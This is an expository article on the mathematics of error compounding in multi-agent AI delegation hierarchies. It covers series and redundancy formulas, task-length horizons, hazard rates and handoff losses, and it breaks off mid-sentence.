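# Probabilistic models of error compounding through delegation hierarchies

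## How the reliability of chains, trees and votes is calculated

In a delegation hierarchy, one AI agent splits a task, hands the parts to other agents and combines what they send back. Each agent is a large language model that uses tools, such as web search, in a loop. Because later work builds on earlier work, a mistake low in the hierarchy can reach the final answer. A system of many fairly reliable steps can therefore be far less reliable than any one step, which is usually called error compounding. Engineers worked out the arithmetic for missiles and electronics decades before language models existed, and people who build agent systems now use it.

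Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a suitable example in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). The task was to name all the board members of the companies in the information technology part of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A single agent searched slowly, one company after another, and failed. A multi-agent system found the answers by dividing the search. The orchestrator, the agent at the top, split the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. The subagents below it were model instances that each received one part, perhaps a batch of companies. Each subagent passed back a report, in this case a list of names.

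The orchestrator often receives only the subagent's report of its work. According to Anthropic's documentation for its programming tool Claude Code, a subagent works in its own context (the text available to the model) and returns only a summary. If a subagent reads an outdated web page and lists a director who left last year, the wrong name looks the same as the correct ones in the report.

Fan-out is the number of subagents that each agent directs, and depth is the number of levels below the top agent. Anthropic's research system usually starts three to five subagents at once and may use more than ten for complex research. By default, the agent software OpenClaw allows each agent up to five active subagents, which can direct their own subagents down to a configurable depth.

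### Chains

The step failure rate, ε, is the probability that one step gives a wrong result when its inputs are right. The condition about inputs matters, because without it a single early mistake would count again at every later step. Two steps are independent if the failure of one leaves the other's chance of failing unchanged. In that case the chance that both succeed is (1−ε) × (1−ε), and for n steps it is

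(1−ε)^n.

Engineers call a chain of steps a series composition, which succeeds only if every step succeeds. If each of 20 steps has a 5% failure rate, the chance of a right answer is 0.95^20, or 36%. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a preprint that proposes voting as a remedy, states that when each step succeeds 99% of the time, the result is right in 90.4% of 10-step workflows, 36.6% of 100-step workflows and 0.004% of 1,000-step workflows.

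Logarithms make the calculation easier. The log-loss of a step is the negative natural logarithm of its success probability, and in a series of independent steps the log-losses add. A step with ε = 5% has a log-loss of 0.0513, so twenty of them have a total of 1.026, and the chain's success probability is again e^−1.026, or about 36%. For the same chain to succeed 90% of the time, the total log-loss must fall to 0.105, or about 0.005 per step, which means cutting each step's failure rate from 5% to about 0.5%. Log-losses also make it easy to compare unequal steps. One step that fails 20% of the time has a log-loss of 0.223 and lowers the chain's success probability more than four steps that each fail 5% of the time.

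The product rule is named after Robert Lusser. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, Lusser joined Germany's V-1 missile programme as a consultant during the Second World War. The first ten missiles had reportedly all exploded on the launch pad or come down early in the English Channel, although their builders had tried to use good parts throughout. Lusser showed that with very many parts in series, the product of their reliabilities can be low even when each is high. According to *Lusser's Law* in The American Spectator, by the mid-1950s he headed the reliability section at Redstone Arsenal, the American rocket centre in Alabama.

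The 36% figure depends on the assumption that steps fail independently, as well as on the failure rate. If each of the 20 steps fails in 5% of runs, but nothing is known about how the failures coincide, the chain's success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. It is 95% if all the failures occur in the same runs. It is 0% if no two occur in the same run, because 20 separate failures at 5% each account for every run.

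*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), a preprint on networks of agents, avoids assuming independence by using a cautious bound, Boole's inequality. The chance that at least one step in the chain fails is at most the sum of the step failure rates, however the failures depend on each other. For five steps at 2%, the sum is 10%, very close to the 9.6% that independence gives. For 20 steps at 5%, it is 100%, so the bound is useless. The bound works for short or very reliable chains, where failure is least worrying.

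Multiplying the success rates of steps that run in order requires somewhat less than full independence. The chance that a run succeeds is always the chance that step one succeeds, times the chance that step two succeeds given that step one did, and so on. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the American standards institute, accordingly requires independence only up to the first failure. The chance of failing at the next step, given success so far, is called the hazard rate. If it stays at ε for all n steps, the chance that the run succeeds is exactly (1−ε)^n, but in long runs the hazard rate may drift up or down.

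### Two kinds of parallel work

Subagents that run at the same time still form a series if the result is right only when all of them are right. This is the case when each one researches a different batch of companies for a single list. Running the batches side by side saves time but doesn't make the list more reliable. Five subagents that are each right 80% of the time produce a fully correct list in 33% of cases, whether they run at the same time or one after another.

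Redundancy means giving several workers the same job so that the system can still succeed if some of them fail. For example, five subagents research the same batch, and the orchestrator needs only some of them to be right. NIST treats series and redundant systems as cases of one model, in which a system of n parts works as long as at least r of them work. The system is a series when r = n and needs only one working part when r = 1, and a majority vote lies between these two cases.

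Write p for a worker's chance of being right, so p = 1−ε. All n workers fail together with probability (1−p)^n, and hence at least one is right with probability

1 − (1−p)^n.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560*, an engineering letter, has the same formula with a separate reliability for each part. For a majority vote among an odd number of workers, one adds up the chances of every winning count. The chance that exactly k of n are right is C(n,k) p^k (1−p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k workers they are. The vote succeeds with probability

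Σ C(n,k) p^k (1−p)^(n−k), for k from (n+1)/2 to n.

For five independent workers the three requirements give very different results:

| What the system needs | Each worker right 80% of the time | Each worker right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All five right | 33% | 1% |
| At least three right | 94% | 32% |
| At least one right | 99.97% | 92% |

The majority row shows that voting improves reliability only when each worker is right more than half the time. Increasing the number of voters from five to eleven raises the 94% to 98.8%, but it lowers the 32%, where workers are right less than half the time, to 25%. The formula slightly underestimates reliability on questions with many possible answers, because wrong votes may be split among different answers, allowing the correct answer to win with less than half the votes. It also assumes that the orchestrator can tell when two answers agree,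 which is easier for a number than for a list of directors whose middle initials may appear in one answer but not another.

The bottom row looks best but is the easiest to misread, because it assumes that somebody recognises the right answer. Five workers who are each right 40% of the time will produce at least one right answer in 92% of cases, but a selector that picks one of the five at random will still be right only 40% of the time. The whole gain from 40% to 92% therefore comes from the selector. If the selector finds the right answer with probability s whenever one is present, the system succeeds with probability s × (1 − (1−p)^n). The value of s may be close to 1 for code with a good set of tests, but perhaps not for a research question.

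In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, GAIA, which requires web browsing and reasoning over several steps, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. This creates a gap between pass@k (at least one of k runs succeeds) and pass^k (all k succeed), which correspond to the bottom and top rows of the table. The researchers also asked the agent after each run how confident it was. On τ-bench, recent models had mostly become better at rating their successes above their failures, but on GAIA they had not noticeably improved, and some of the newest were worse. This is only indirect evidence about selection, because the test compares confidence across different tasks, while a selector has to rank several answers to the same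 task. Still, GAIA is the benchmark closer to the board-member search, so an agent's own confidence looks like a weak basis for choosing among answers to research questions of that kind.

Both redundancy formulas rest on independence between workers. The failure correlation, ρ, measures departures from it: ρ is zero when two workers fail independently on the same item and one when they always fail together. For two workers with the same failure rate, the chance that both fail is

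ε² + ρ ε(1−ε).

At ε = 20%, both workers fail 4% of the time if they are independent, 12% if ρ = 0.5 and 20% if ρ = 1, when the second worker adds nothing. The same correlation helps in a series, where both workers must be right. They succeed 64% of the time if independent and 72% if ρ = 0.5, because their failures overlap and so affect fewer runs. The product rule therefore underestimates reliability when errors are correlated, and the redundancy formulas overestimate it. In a deep tree of votes, correlation can even make adding levels reduce reliability, as *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) derives for voters with correlated errors and lossy messages.

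### Trees

A hierarchy with fan-out b has one agent at the top, b below it, b² below those, and so on down to b^d at depth d. Call the total N. Multiplying N by b shifts every term one level down, so bN − N leaves only b^(d+1) − 1, and

N = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1).

If every agent fails with probability ε, nobody checks anything and the final answer needs every part, the tree is a series of N steps. It succeeds with probability (1−ε)^N. With a failure rate of 2% and a fan-out of 4:

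| Depth | Agents | Whole answer right | Average share of bottom-level results that arrive right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 90% | 96% |
| 2 | 21 | 65% | 94% |
| 3 | 85 | 18% | 92% |

Reliability falls steeply because the number of agents grows exponentially with depth, and reliability falls exponentially with the number of agents. A failure rate of 2% per agent is not pessimistic, since an agent that makes ten tool calls, each with a 1-in-500 chance of error, already fails about that often. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) applies similar reasoning to harm in systems whose agents create further agents as they run, where each agent with the authority to act adds another chance of an irreversible failure.

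Most of the drop in reliability to 18% comes from the size of the task rather than from delegation. The formula depends on the number of steps and not on their arrangement, so a chain of 85 steps also has an 18% chance of success. Of the 85 agents, 64 sit at the bottom and do the searching. One agent that did those 64 pieces of work alone, with the same 2% chance of error on each, would get everything right 27% of the time. The 21 agents that plan and merge account for the drop from 27% to 18%. A lone agent might also make errors on more than 2% of the pieces as its context fills, which is a common argument for splitting the work.

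The last column of the table shows how much the tree's reliability depends on what counts as success. A single bottom-level result arrives intact if the agent that found it and every agent above it did their work properly. At depth 3 that means four agents and a probability of 0.98^4, or about 92%. The tree is good enough for a user who can accept a list that is 92% right, but a user who needs every name has only an 18% chance of getting them all. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026), a single-author preprint, models agent trees with partial credit, counting the findings that survive to the top.

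The same preprint tests a product formula of this kind on 1,012 recorded runs from five multi-agent frameworks. The runs are labelled for whether the agents' work had drifted from what other agents had asked. If each brief goes wrong independently at the same rate ε, the share of runs with at least one such failure is 1 − (1−ε)^h for h briefs, which must rise with h. The share rose clearly in Magentic. It seemed to rise in ChatDev too, but with wide uncertainty, and in the other three frameworks the number of briefs hardly varied. The estimated failure rate was about 6% per brief.

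At that rate, the formula gives a failure share of 59% for a typical ChatDev run, which has 14 briefs; the labels show 62%. For Magentic, with 17 briefs, the formula gives 66% and the labels show 60%. For MetaGPT, with only 4, the formula gives 22% and the labels show 63%. To close that gap, the model needs a separate baseline failure probability for each framework, independent of the number of briefs. Causation can also run the other way, as the preprint acknowledges, because a run that has gone wrong tends to loop and so log more briefs. The product form is consistent with the labels in two frameworks, one of which supports it strongly.

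### The assumptions behind the formulas

Six assumptions stand behind the calculations, and each can fail separately.

1. Every step has the same failure rate. Planning a search and looking up one company are different kinds of work, so a realistic product needs a factor for each. Measuring those factors is hard. Hardware engineers can take failure probabilities from data sheets, and as *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out, no such sheet exists for an LLM agent. The preprint works with ranges instead of single values, and the ranges depend partly on how people use the system.

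2. Steps fail independently of one another. In a chain this comes down to a constant hazard rate: an agent that has done 50 steps correctly is exactly as likely to fail on the next as it was at the start.

3. Workers fail independently of one another. In Claude Code, subagents that a user defines run by default on the same model as the conversation that starts them, so they have the same training and may have the same blind spots. They can also share a common cause, one fault that makes several workers fail together. If the orchestrator's brief names the wrong share index, all five subagents will research the wrong companies and agree with one another. *More Agents, More Reliable?* makes the point in general form: copies of the last agent in a line cannot mask an error that all of them receive from upstream.

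4. Nothing repairs a mistake. Anthropic's research system retries failed operations, resumes from checkpoints and tells agents when a tool is failing so that they can adapt. An orchestrator may also check reports before using them, and if it catches and corrects some of the wrong ones, the effective failure rate falls below ε.

5. Handoffs lose nothing, in either direction. Anthropic found early on that short briefs such as an instruction to research the semiconductor shortage led one subagent to the car-chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Going upward, a report leaves things out. Rong He looked at 550 cases in which a search returned a single result and found that the agent's next turn mentioned it only 57% of the time. Some of those results may have deserved to be ignored, and a search tool is not a subagent, so 57% is a poor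 estimate of what a report preserves. It does show that information can be lost at a step where nothing has visibly gone wrong.

6. The combiner is faultless. The voting formulas have no term for the agent that counts the votes or merges the lists. NIST's method for mixed systems puts one back: replace each redundant group with a single part of the same reliability, then treat what remains as a series. Take the tree of depth 1 from the table, with four parts and a 2% failure rate, and give each part to three subagents who vote. A trio fails only 0.12% of the time if its members are independent, and the success rate of the whole rises from 90% to 97.5%. About four fifths of the remaining failure is the orchestrator's own 2%, which extra subagents cannot reduce.

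## Long task runs and the constant failure rate model

In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun applied the product rule to language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token is wrong with probability e, independently of the rest, an output of n tokens is right with probability (1−e)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. LeCun concluded on a slide that such models are "doomed". Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute this argument in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They illustrate it with an error rate of 1%, at which a 100-token answer is right only 37% of the time.

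The argument assumes that the error rate never changes and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make the same assumptions for steps instead of tokens and solve for task length. If p is the accuracy of one step, the chance of a run without errors falls to s after ln s / ln p steps. At 99% accuracy it falls to 50% after 69 steps, and at 99.9% after 693. This gain of 0.9 percentage points makes the achievable task ten times as long, so the formula also allows an optimistic reading.

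### The half-life model

Much of the evidence on long runs comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks. The tasks ranged from picking out a shell script in a list of files (3 seconds) to projects of eight hours or more. They ran each AI agent about eight times on each task and fitted a curve of the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the time the task takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%.

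Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a single number could describe each agent. Suppose the agent has a constant hazard rate λ for every minute that a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then e^(−λt), so the log-loss grows in proportion to the length. The length T at which it succeeds with probability p satisfies e^(−λT) = p, which gives T = −ln p / λ. Dividing the 80% horizon by the 50% horizon removes λ:

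T80 / T50 = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322.

Under this model, the 50% horizon works like a radioactive half-life, so an agent has a 25% chance of completing a task twice that long. The 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon, and for 99% reliability a task must be about 1/70 as long as the 50% horizon. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any subtask fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

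METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80% success, a ratio of 25%. Ord considered this close enough to the half-life model's 32%, given the noise. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 17% to 25% as long as 50% horizons. The ratio was only 9% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, whose horizons were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the 27 minutes is right, the half-life model implies a 50% horizon of only 84 minutes.

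Some of that gap may be noise, since METR had few tasks long enough to test the strongest models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the estimate for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

The ratios are also less direct than they look, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve. METR's curve is

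S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives a ratio of 4^(−1/β), so the ratio is just the steepness in another form. A ratio of 25% means β = 1, and 9% means β = 0.58. The choice of curve matters most for high reliability. With a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while METR's curve with β = 0.58 gives 7 seconds. Kwa and colleagues say they have too little data to measure horizons confidently even at 95%.

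A ratio below 32% means that success falls more gradually with task length than a constant hazard rate allows. An obvious explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Ord adopted this view in a blog post in February 2026. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes him as saying that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Fergus Hamilton had reached a similar result in an earlier blog post by fitting Weibull curves, e^(−(t/s)^κ), in which κ = 1 means a constant hazard and κ < 1 means a falling one. Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans.

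### Mixtures of easy and hard tasks

Zhao's November 2026 preprint shows why the conclusion does not follow. Each task in METR's suite has only one length, so the curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones. If tasks also differ in difficulty, the overall hazard rate can fall even if it does not fall within any single task.

Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% chance of failure at each step, the other half have a 20% chance, and neither rate changes. After 20 steps, 82% of runs on the easy tasks and 1% of runs on the hard tasks survive, or 41% of all runs. Applying the average failure rate of 10.5% to every step instead gives a survival rate of 0.895^20, or 11%.

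| Steps completed | Easy tasks' share of surviving runs | Chance of failing at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 74% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 89% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 99% | 1.3% |

The hazard rate falls to about an eighth of its starting value only because the hard tasks drop out. In this mixture, success falls to 80% after 2.1 steps and to 50% after 10.4, so the 80% horizon is 21% of the 50% horizon, which is similar to METR's ratio.

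An average step failure rate therefore predicts a chain's performance poorly. The 11% forecast is too low for the mixture as a whole, far too low for the easy tasks, and too high for the hard ones.

Ord's 2025 paper mentioned this possibility in a footnote, and Zhao works out its extent. In Zhao's model, an agent completes a task of length t with probability e^(−Z(t/s)^k), where Z is the task's difficulty and s sets the time scale. The hazard within a task is constant if k = 1, rises if k > 1 and falls if k < 1. Zhao proves that a METR curve with steepness β is compatible with every k ≥ β. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5, with β = 0.58, could therefore come from falling, constant or rising hazards. A curve determines the direction of the hazard only if β > 1, in which case the hazard must rise.

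Tasks that take a person the same amount of time differ a great deal for AI agents, as Kwa and colleagues say of their own suite. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark of 396 tasks. Document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls from an agent, while software tasks of the same human length need 15 to 25. Even if every tool call were equally risky, the two groups would have very different hazard rates per human minute.

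### What repeated runs add

Running the same task twice supplies the missing information, because both runs face the same difficulty. With a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long one does. In the mixture above, two runs of a 10-step task both succeed 41% of the time, the same as the success rate of one 20-step run.

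Squaring the success probability e^(−Z(t/s)^k) doubles the exponent, as does multiplying t by 2^(1/k), so two runs of length t both succeed as often as one run of length 2^(1/k) × t. If k = 2, two successes at one hour are as likely as one success at 1.4 hours. If k = 0.5, the matching length is four hours. The more often repeated runs have the same outcome, the shorter the matching length and the higher the estimate of k.

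Zhao applied the rule to METR's public records of individual runs on the original suite of 170 tasks and a revised suite of 228. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the revised suite, and the new estimates generally lay within the earlier confidence intervals. Zhao found no model in either set of records whose 95% interval clearly indicated a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the original records, the intervals indicated a rising hazard.

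Zhao cites another analysis of the same records that gives some support to the same conclusion. It found that the horizon at which four runs all succeed is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for one run, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

The evidence for rising hazards depends on which records and tasks are used. Runs that start together may share a server problem, and their agreement would then look like a rising hazard, so Zhao compared runs from different batches. The result held for all five models in the original records, but in the revised records it held for only three of the five that allowed the comparison. When Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured, none of the ten strongest models in the revised records clearly had a rising hazard. The method also assumes that the mix of difficulties is the same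 at every task length.

Even a sound estimate of k above 1 would have two possible explanations. The agent may become less reliable as it works, or difficulty may grow faster across tasks than the time humans take to complete them. Zhao notes that telling these apart requires testing the same task at several lengths.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Artificial tasks make such tests possible. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that linked common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. A constant failure rate would have to be at least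 4.5% per turn to produce that result.

To find the cause, the researchers rewrote the chat history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each new addition separately, so a correct addition to a wrong total still counted as correct. With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat below its starting level, which they attribute to the longer context. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors grew.

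The exception was Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which reason at length before answering. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Leading models now generally reason before they answer, so self-conditioning may matter less for current agents than for most models in the experiment. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning on realistic agent benchmarks, including GAIA, but they warn that their artificial task leaves out many sources of error in real work.

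*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), a single-author preprint, covers nine models, four kinds of artificial task and 10,664 runs. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links and could find each link only by inspecting the one before it. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with 2 or 4 links, but its success rate was 67% with 8 and 27% with 16. At a constant hazard, a 67% success rate over 8 links implies 45% over 16. Between 8 and 16 links, Llama-3.3-70B also fell from 67% to zero, and Qwen2.5-72B from 87% to 13%. The published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only about 15 runs. Even so, the three drops suggest that the hazard rises on this task.

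The preprint's more general evidence is weaker. Averaged over long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, which Mittal interprets as a rising hazard. But Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered after a mistake. If the scoring counts a step as wrong because it carries forward an earlier error, the share of correct steps would fall even at a constant hazard. A curve with a constant hazard per step fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

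Mittal's forecast for real benchmarks uses an average step accuracy of 61% and gives a success rate of 42% for 8-step tasks, but a constant accuracy of 61% per step would give only 2% (0.61^8). Averaging separate curves for strong and weak models could produce a decline as slow as the forecast's, because the average would be a mixture like the one above.

### Positive correlation between steps

Khanal and colleagues also argue that long tasks go worse than the product rule predicts because errors are positively correlated. An agent that has become confused tends to stay confused. They conclude that this correlation makes failure exponentially worse than if errors were independent. But if each step's overall failure rate stays the same, positive correlation makes the whole task less likely to fail.

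As with two workers in a series, fewer runs fail when the steps' failures tend to fall in the same runs. This holds for longer chains if success on the earlier steps never lowers a step's chance of success below its overall value of 1−ε. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then a product of n conditional chances, each at least 1−ε, so it is at least (1−ε)^n. Positive correlation between pairs of steps is not quite enough to guarantee this bound.

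The appendix to *Beyond pass@1* correctly states that correlation makes the number of failures vary more between runs, but its formula lowers the chance of success instead of raising it. For the earlier chain of 20 steps, each with a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives a chance of success of at most 0.004% when all the failures fall in the same runs. The correct figure is 95%.

The data do not support the claim that models do worse on long tasks than independence predicts. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models on tasks in four length groups, for 23,392 runs. To predict success on long tasks under independence, they raised each model's success rate on short tasks to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B this gave 33%, and the observed rate was 22%. But by the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better than predicted, and only Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air did worse. On medium-length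 tasks, for which the researchers squared the short-task rate, the models split about evenly. Average success was also no lower on very long tasks (52%) than on long ones (51%).

Khanal and colleagues found that the share of GLM-4.5 Air runs that failed before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. Failures that early are at least as much evidence of harder tasks as of compounding errors, although the pattern looks like growing confusion.

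A failure rate that rises after an error differs from correlation at a fixed overall rate. Suppose an agent fails 2% of the time at each step until its first mistake, and 20% of the time at each step after that. Its average failure rate over 20 steps is 5%. Applying the product rule to that average gives a 36% chance of a run without mistakes, but the actual chance is 0.98^20, or 67%, because the higher rate begins only after the first mistake.

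The same reasoning applies to self-conditioning. When one mistake ruins the result, further mistakes make no difference. They matter when the agent could still have repaired the first one, or when a partly correct report is useful. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, a flawless run becomes less likely because accuracy falls in a long context that contains no errors, not because of self-conditioning.

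### Decisive steps and repairs

Arbuzov and colleagues object to LeCun's argument on different grounds: most tokens hardly matter. They cite a measurement by Fang and colleagues in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. They divide an output of n tokens into k key tokens, which carry facts or logical turns, and the rest, which grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. With separate error rates for the two groups, the chance of a correct output is about

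(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k).

If a 100-token answer has 9 key tokens with a 1% error rate, and the others are always right, it succeeds 91% of the time, compared with 37% if every token had that error rate. Success still declines exponentially if key tokens remain 9% of the text. A 1,000-token answer would then have 90 of them and succeed only 40% of the time. The decline is slower than exponential only if the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the text or stops growing, perhaps because even a book depends on a limited number of decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and say that nobody has yet measured k and the error rates of key and other tokens together on one benchmark.

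Agent steps differ in this way in Mittal's tasks. Success fell fastest when models had to apply a series of edits to a short string, where one wrong edit spoils everything after it. For the strongest models, it fell most slowly when they had to follow one variable through a list that also contained irrelevant assignments. Many steps in that list could not affect the answer, so counting them all would overstate the length of the chain.

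Correcting mistakes lowers an agent's failure rate, but its effect on the shape of the success curve is less clear. If an agent notices and corrects a fixed share r of its mistakes before they do harm, the effective failure rate per step is ε(1−r). With ε = 5% and r = 80%, the rate falls to 1%, and a 20-step run succeeds 82% of the time instead of 36%. Success still declines exponentially with length, but the half-life is about five times longer. METR's records suggest that agents have become better at correcting their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues found that 12 of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 failed because the agent repeated actions that did not work. Only 2 of 32 failed runs by OpenAI's later model o1 failed that way, although 16 failed because the agent gave up too early.

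In METR's data, human success was about 50% on tasks of 1.5 hours and above 20% at 12 hours. With a constant hazard, the success rate at 12 hours would be 0.4%, because 12 hours is eight half-lives. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, apparently by counting each doubling of length as one half-life.) Ord suggested that people may correct failed subtasks more often than the agents he studied, but he also pointed out that combining stronger and weaker people in one curve would make it fall more slowly even if nobody corrected anything.

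## A ledger split among successive agents

An agent's context fills up as it works, and Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes in a long context even when it contained no errors. An agent's late steps may therefore be riskier than its early ones. A fresh agent could take over with a short context, but it would have only the information its predecessor had written down. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026), a preprint with published code and data, puts both effects into one formula and tests it on a bookkeeping task. The paper tries to reconcile earlier theorems that seem to contradict each other, some favouring a single agent and one favouring several.

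### Theorems for one agent and for several

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a single agent should do at least as well as a chain of agents with the same total number of thinking tokens. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the message that one agent in a chain passes to the next. Since M depends only on C, it can't contain more information about Y than C does:

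I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M).

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The rule is called the data processing inequality, and it also limits error rates. A single agent that has C could write the message M itself and then decide from M alone, as the next agent in the chain would. The single agent's lowest achievable error rate is therefore no higher than the chain's.

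Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) prove a more general version in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. It covers any loop-free network of agents, including agents with their own tools. No such network can beat an ideal decision maker who sees everything the agents saw. In the search for board members, this decision maker would have read every page that any subagent opened.

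The same paper gives a formula for the information a message loses. Suppose the final agent states a probability for each possible answer and is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. Replacing the full information H with a message M then lowers the expected score by I(Y;H|M), the information about the answer Y that is in H but missing from M. These losses add up along a line of agents, as log-losses do in a series.

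Ao and colleagues illustrate this with 200 four-option questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% correctly on its own, 41.2% as a relay of two agents and 22.5% as a relay of five, which is below chance. The drop is steep because only the first agent saw the question, and in the three-agent relay that agent was told to analyse it without answering. When the agents passed on a probability for each option instead of prose, a relay of three got 75.2% right on a subset of 50 questions, compared with 58.1% for prose. The experiment shows how much accuracy a bad handoff can lose, but an orchestrator would normally pass on the question.

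Tran and Kiela ran a fairer comparison, using questions that require several linked facts. They gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same limit on thinking tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% over four models and two benchmarks, and a chain of agents averaged 37.9%. With 10,000 tokens, the gap was about the same, but three of the other designs came within 0.6 percentage points of the single agent. The chain did better than the single agent only with 100 tokens (36.4% against 29.0%), which is too few for useful reasoning.

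Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a workshop paper, reach a more favourable result for multi-agent systems. They prove that the relative gain from using several agents grows without limit as the number of steps increases. In their model, a single agent gets each step right with probability p, and all n steps with probability p^n. In the multi-agent system, N agents answer every step independently, and a selector finds the right answer with probability r if at least one agent has it. The system succeeds with probability

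[r(1 − (1−p)^N)]^n.

The published definition applies r only once, but Anchan and Sen point out that the proofs apply it at every step. With p = 95%, three agents and r = 99%, the system succeeds 82% of the time over 20 steps and the single agent 36%, a ratio of 2.3. Over 100 steps, they succeed 36% and 0.6% of the time, a ratio of about 61. The gain depends on a good selector, because with r = 94% the system would do worse than the single agent at every length. The relative gain also grows with the range of capabilities each step requires, up to a ceiling.

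This result concerns redundancy, not splitting a chain. Tang and colleagues allow N calls at every step where the single agent makes one, and nobody hands anything over. The theorems differ in these assumptions:

| | Failure rate grows with context | Handoffs can lose information | Equal budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Kiela, theorem | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ao and colleagues | No | Yes | No budget in the model |
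| Tang and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Anchan and Sen | Yes | Yes | Yes, per step |

The first column matters most for splitting a chain. The theorems in favour of a single agent concern the best possible use of the information in its context, but a real model may fail to find or use that information. Tran and Kiela acknowledge this and tested it by corrupting the context of Qwen3-30B. The single agent still did better than the chain when they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, but did worse at 70%. When they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent kept a small lead even at the highest level of corruption. Because they set the amount of corruption themselves, the test can't show how long a task must be before ordinary work degrades a single agent's context enough for the chain to do better.

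### The crossover

Anchan and Sen let the failure rate depend on how much text an agent has accumulated. Their running example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. They chose the values below to be plausible and did not measure them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| L | Number of steps in the task | Varies |
| c₀ | Length of the task statement | 1,000 tokens |
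| k | Text that each step adds to the context | 400 tokens |
| s | Length of the note for the next agent | 300 tokens |
| g(c) | Log-loss of a step with c tokens in context | 0.002 + 0.000005c |
| λ | Increase in g per token | 0.000005 |
| h | Handoff loss | 0.02 |
| m | Steps per agent | Varies |

The handoff loss, h, is the extra log-loss from starting an agent with a note instead of the full record, after removing the effect of context length. A value of 0.02 is equivalent to adding one step that fails 2% of the time.

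Suppose first that each agent does one step and then hands over. At step t, a single agent would have c₀ + kt tokens in its context, while a fresh agent has only c₀ + s + k. The fresh agent therefore lowers the log-loss of that step by

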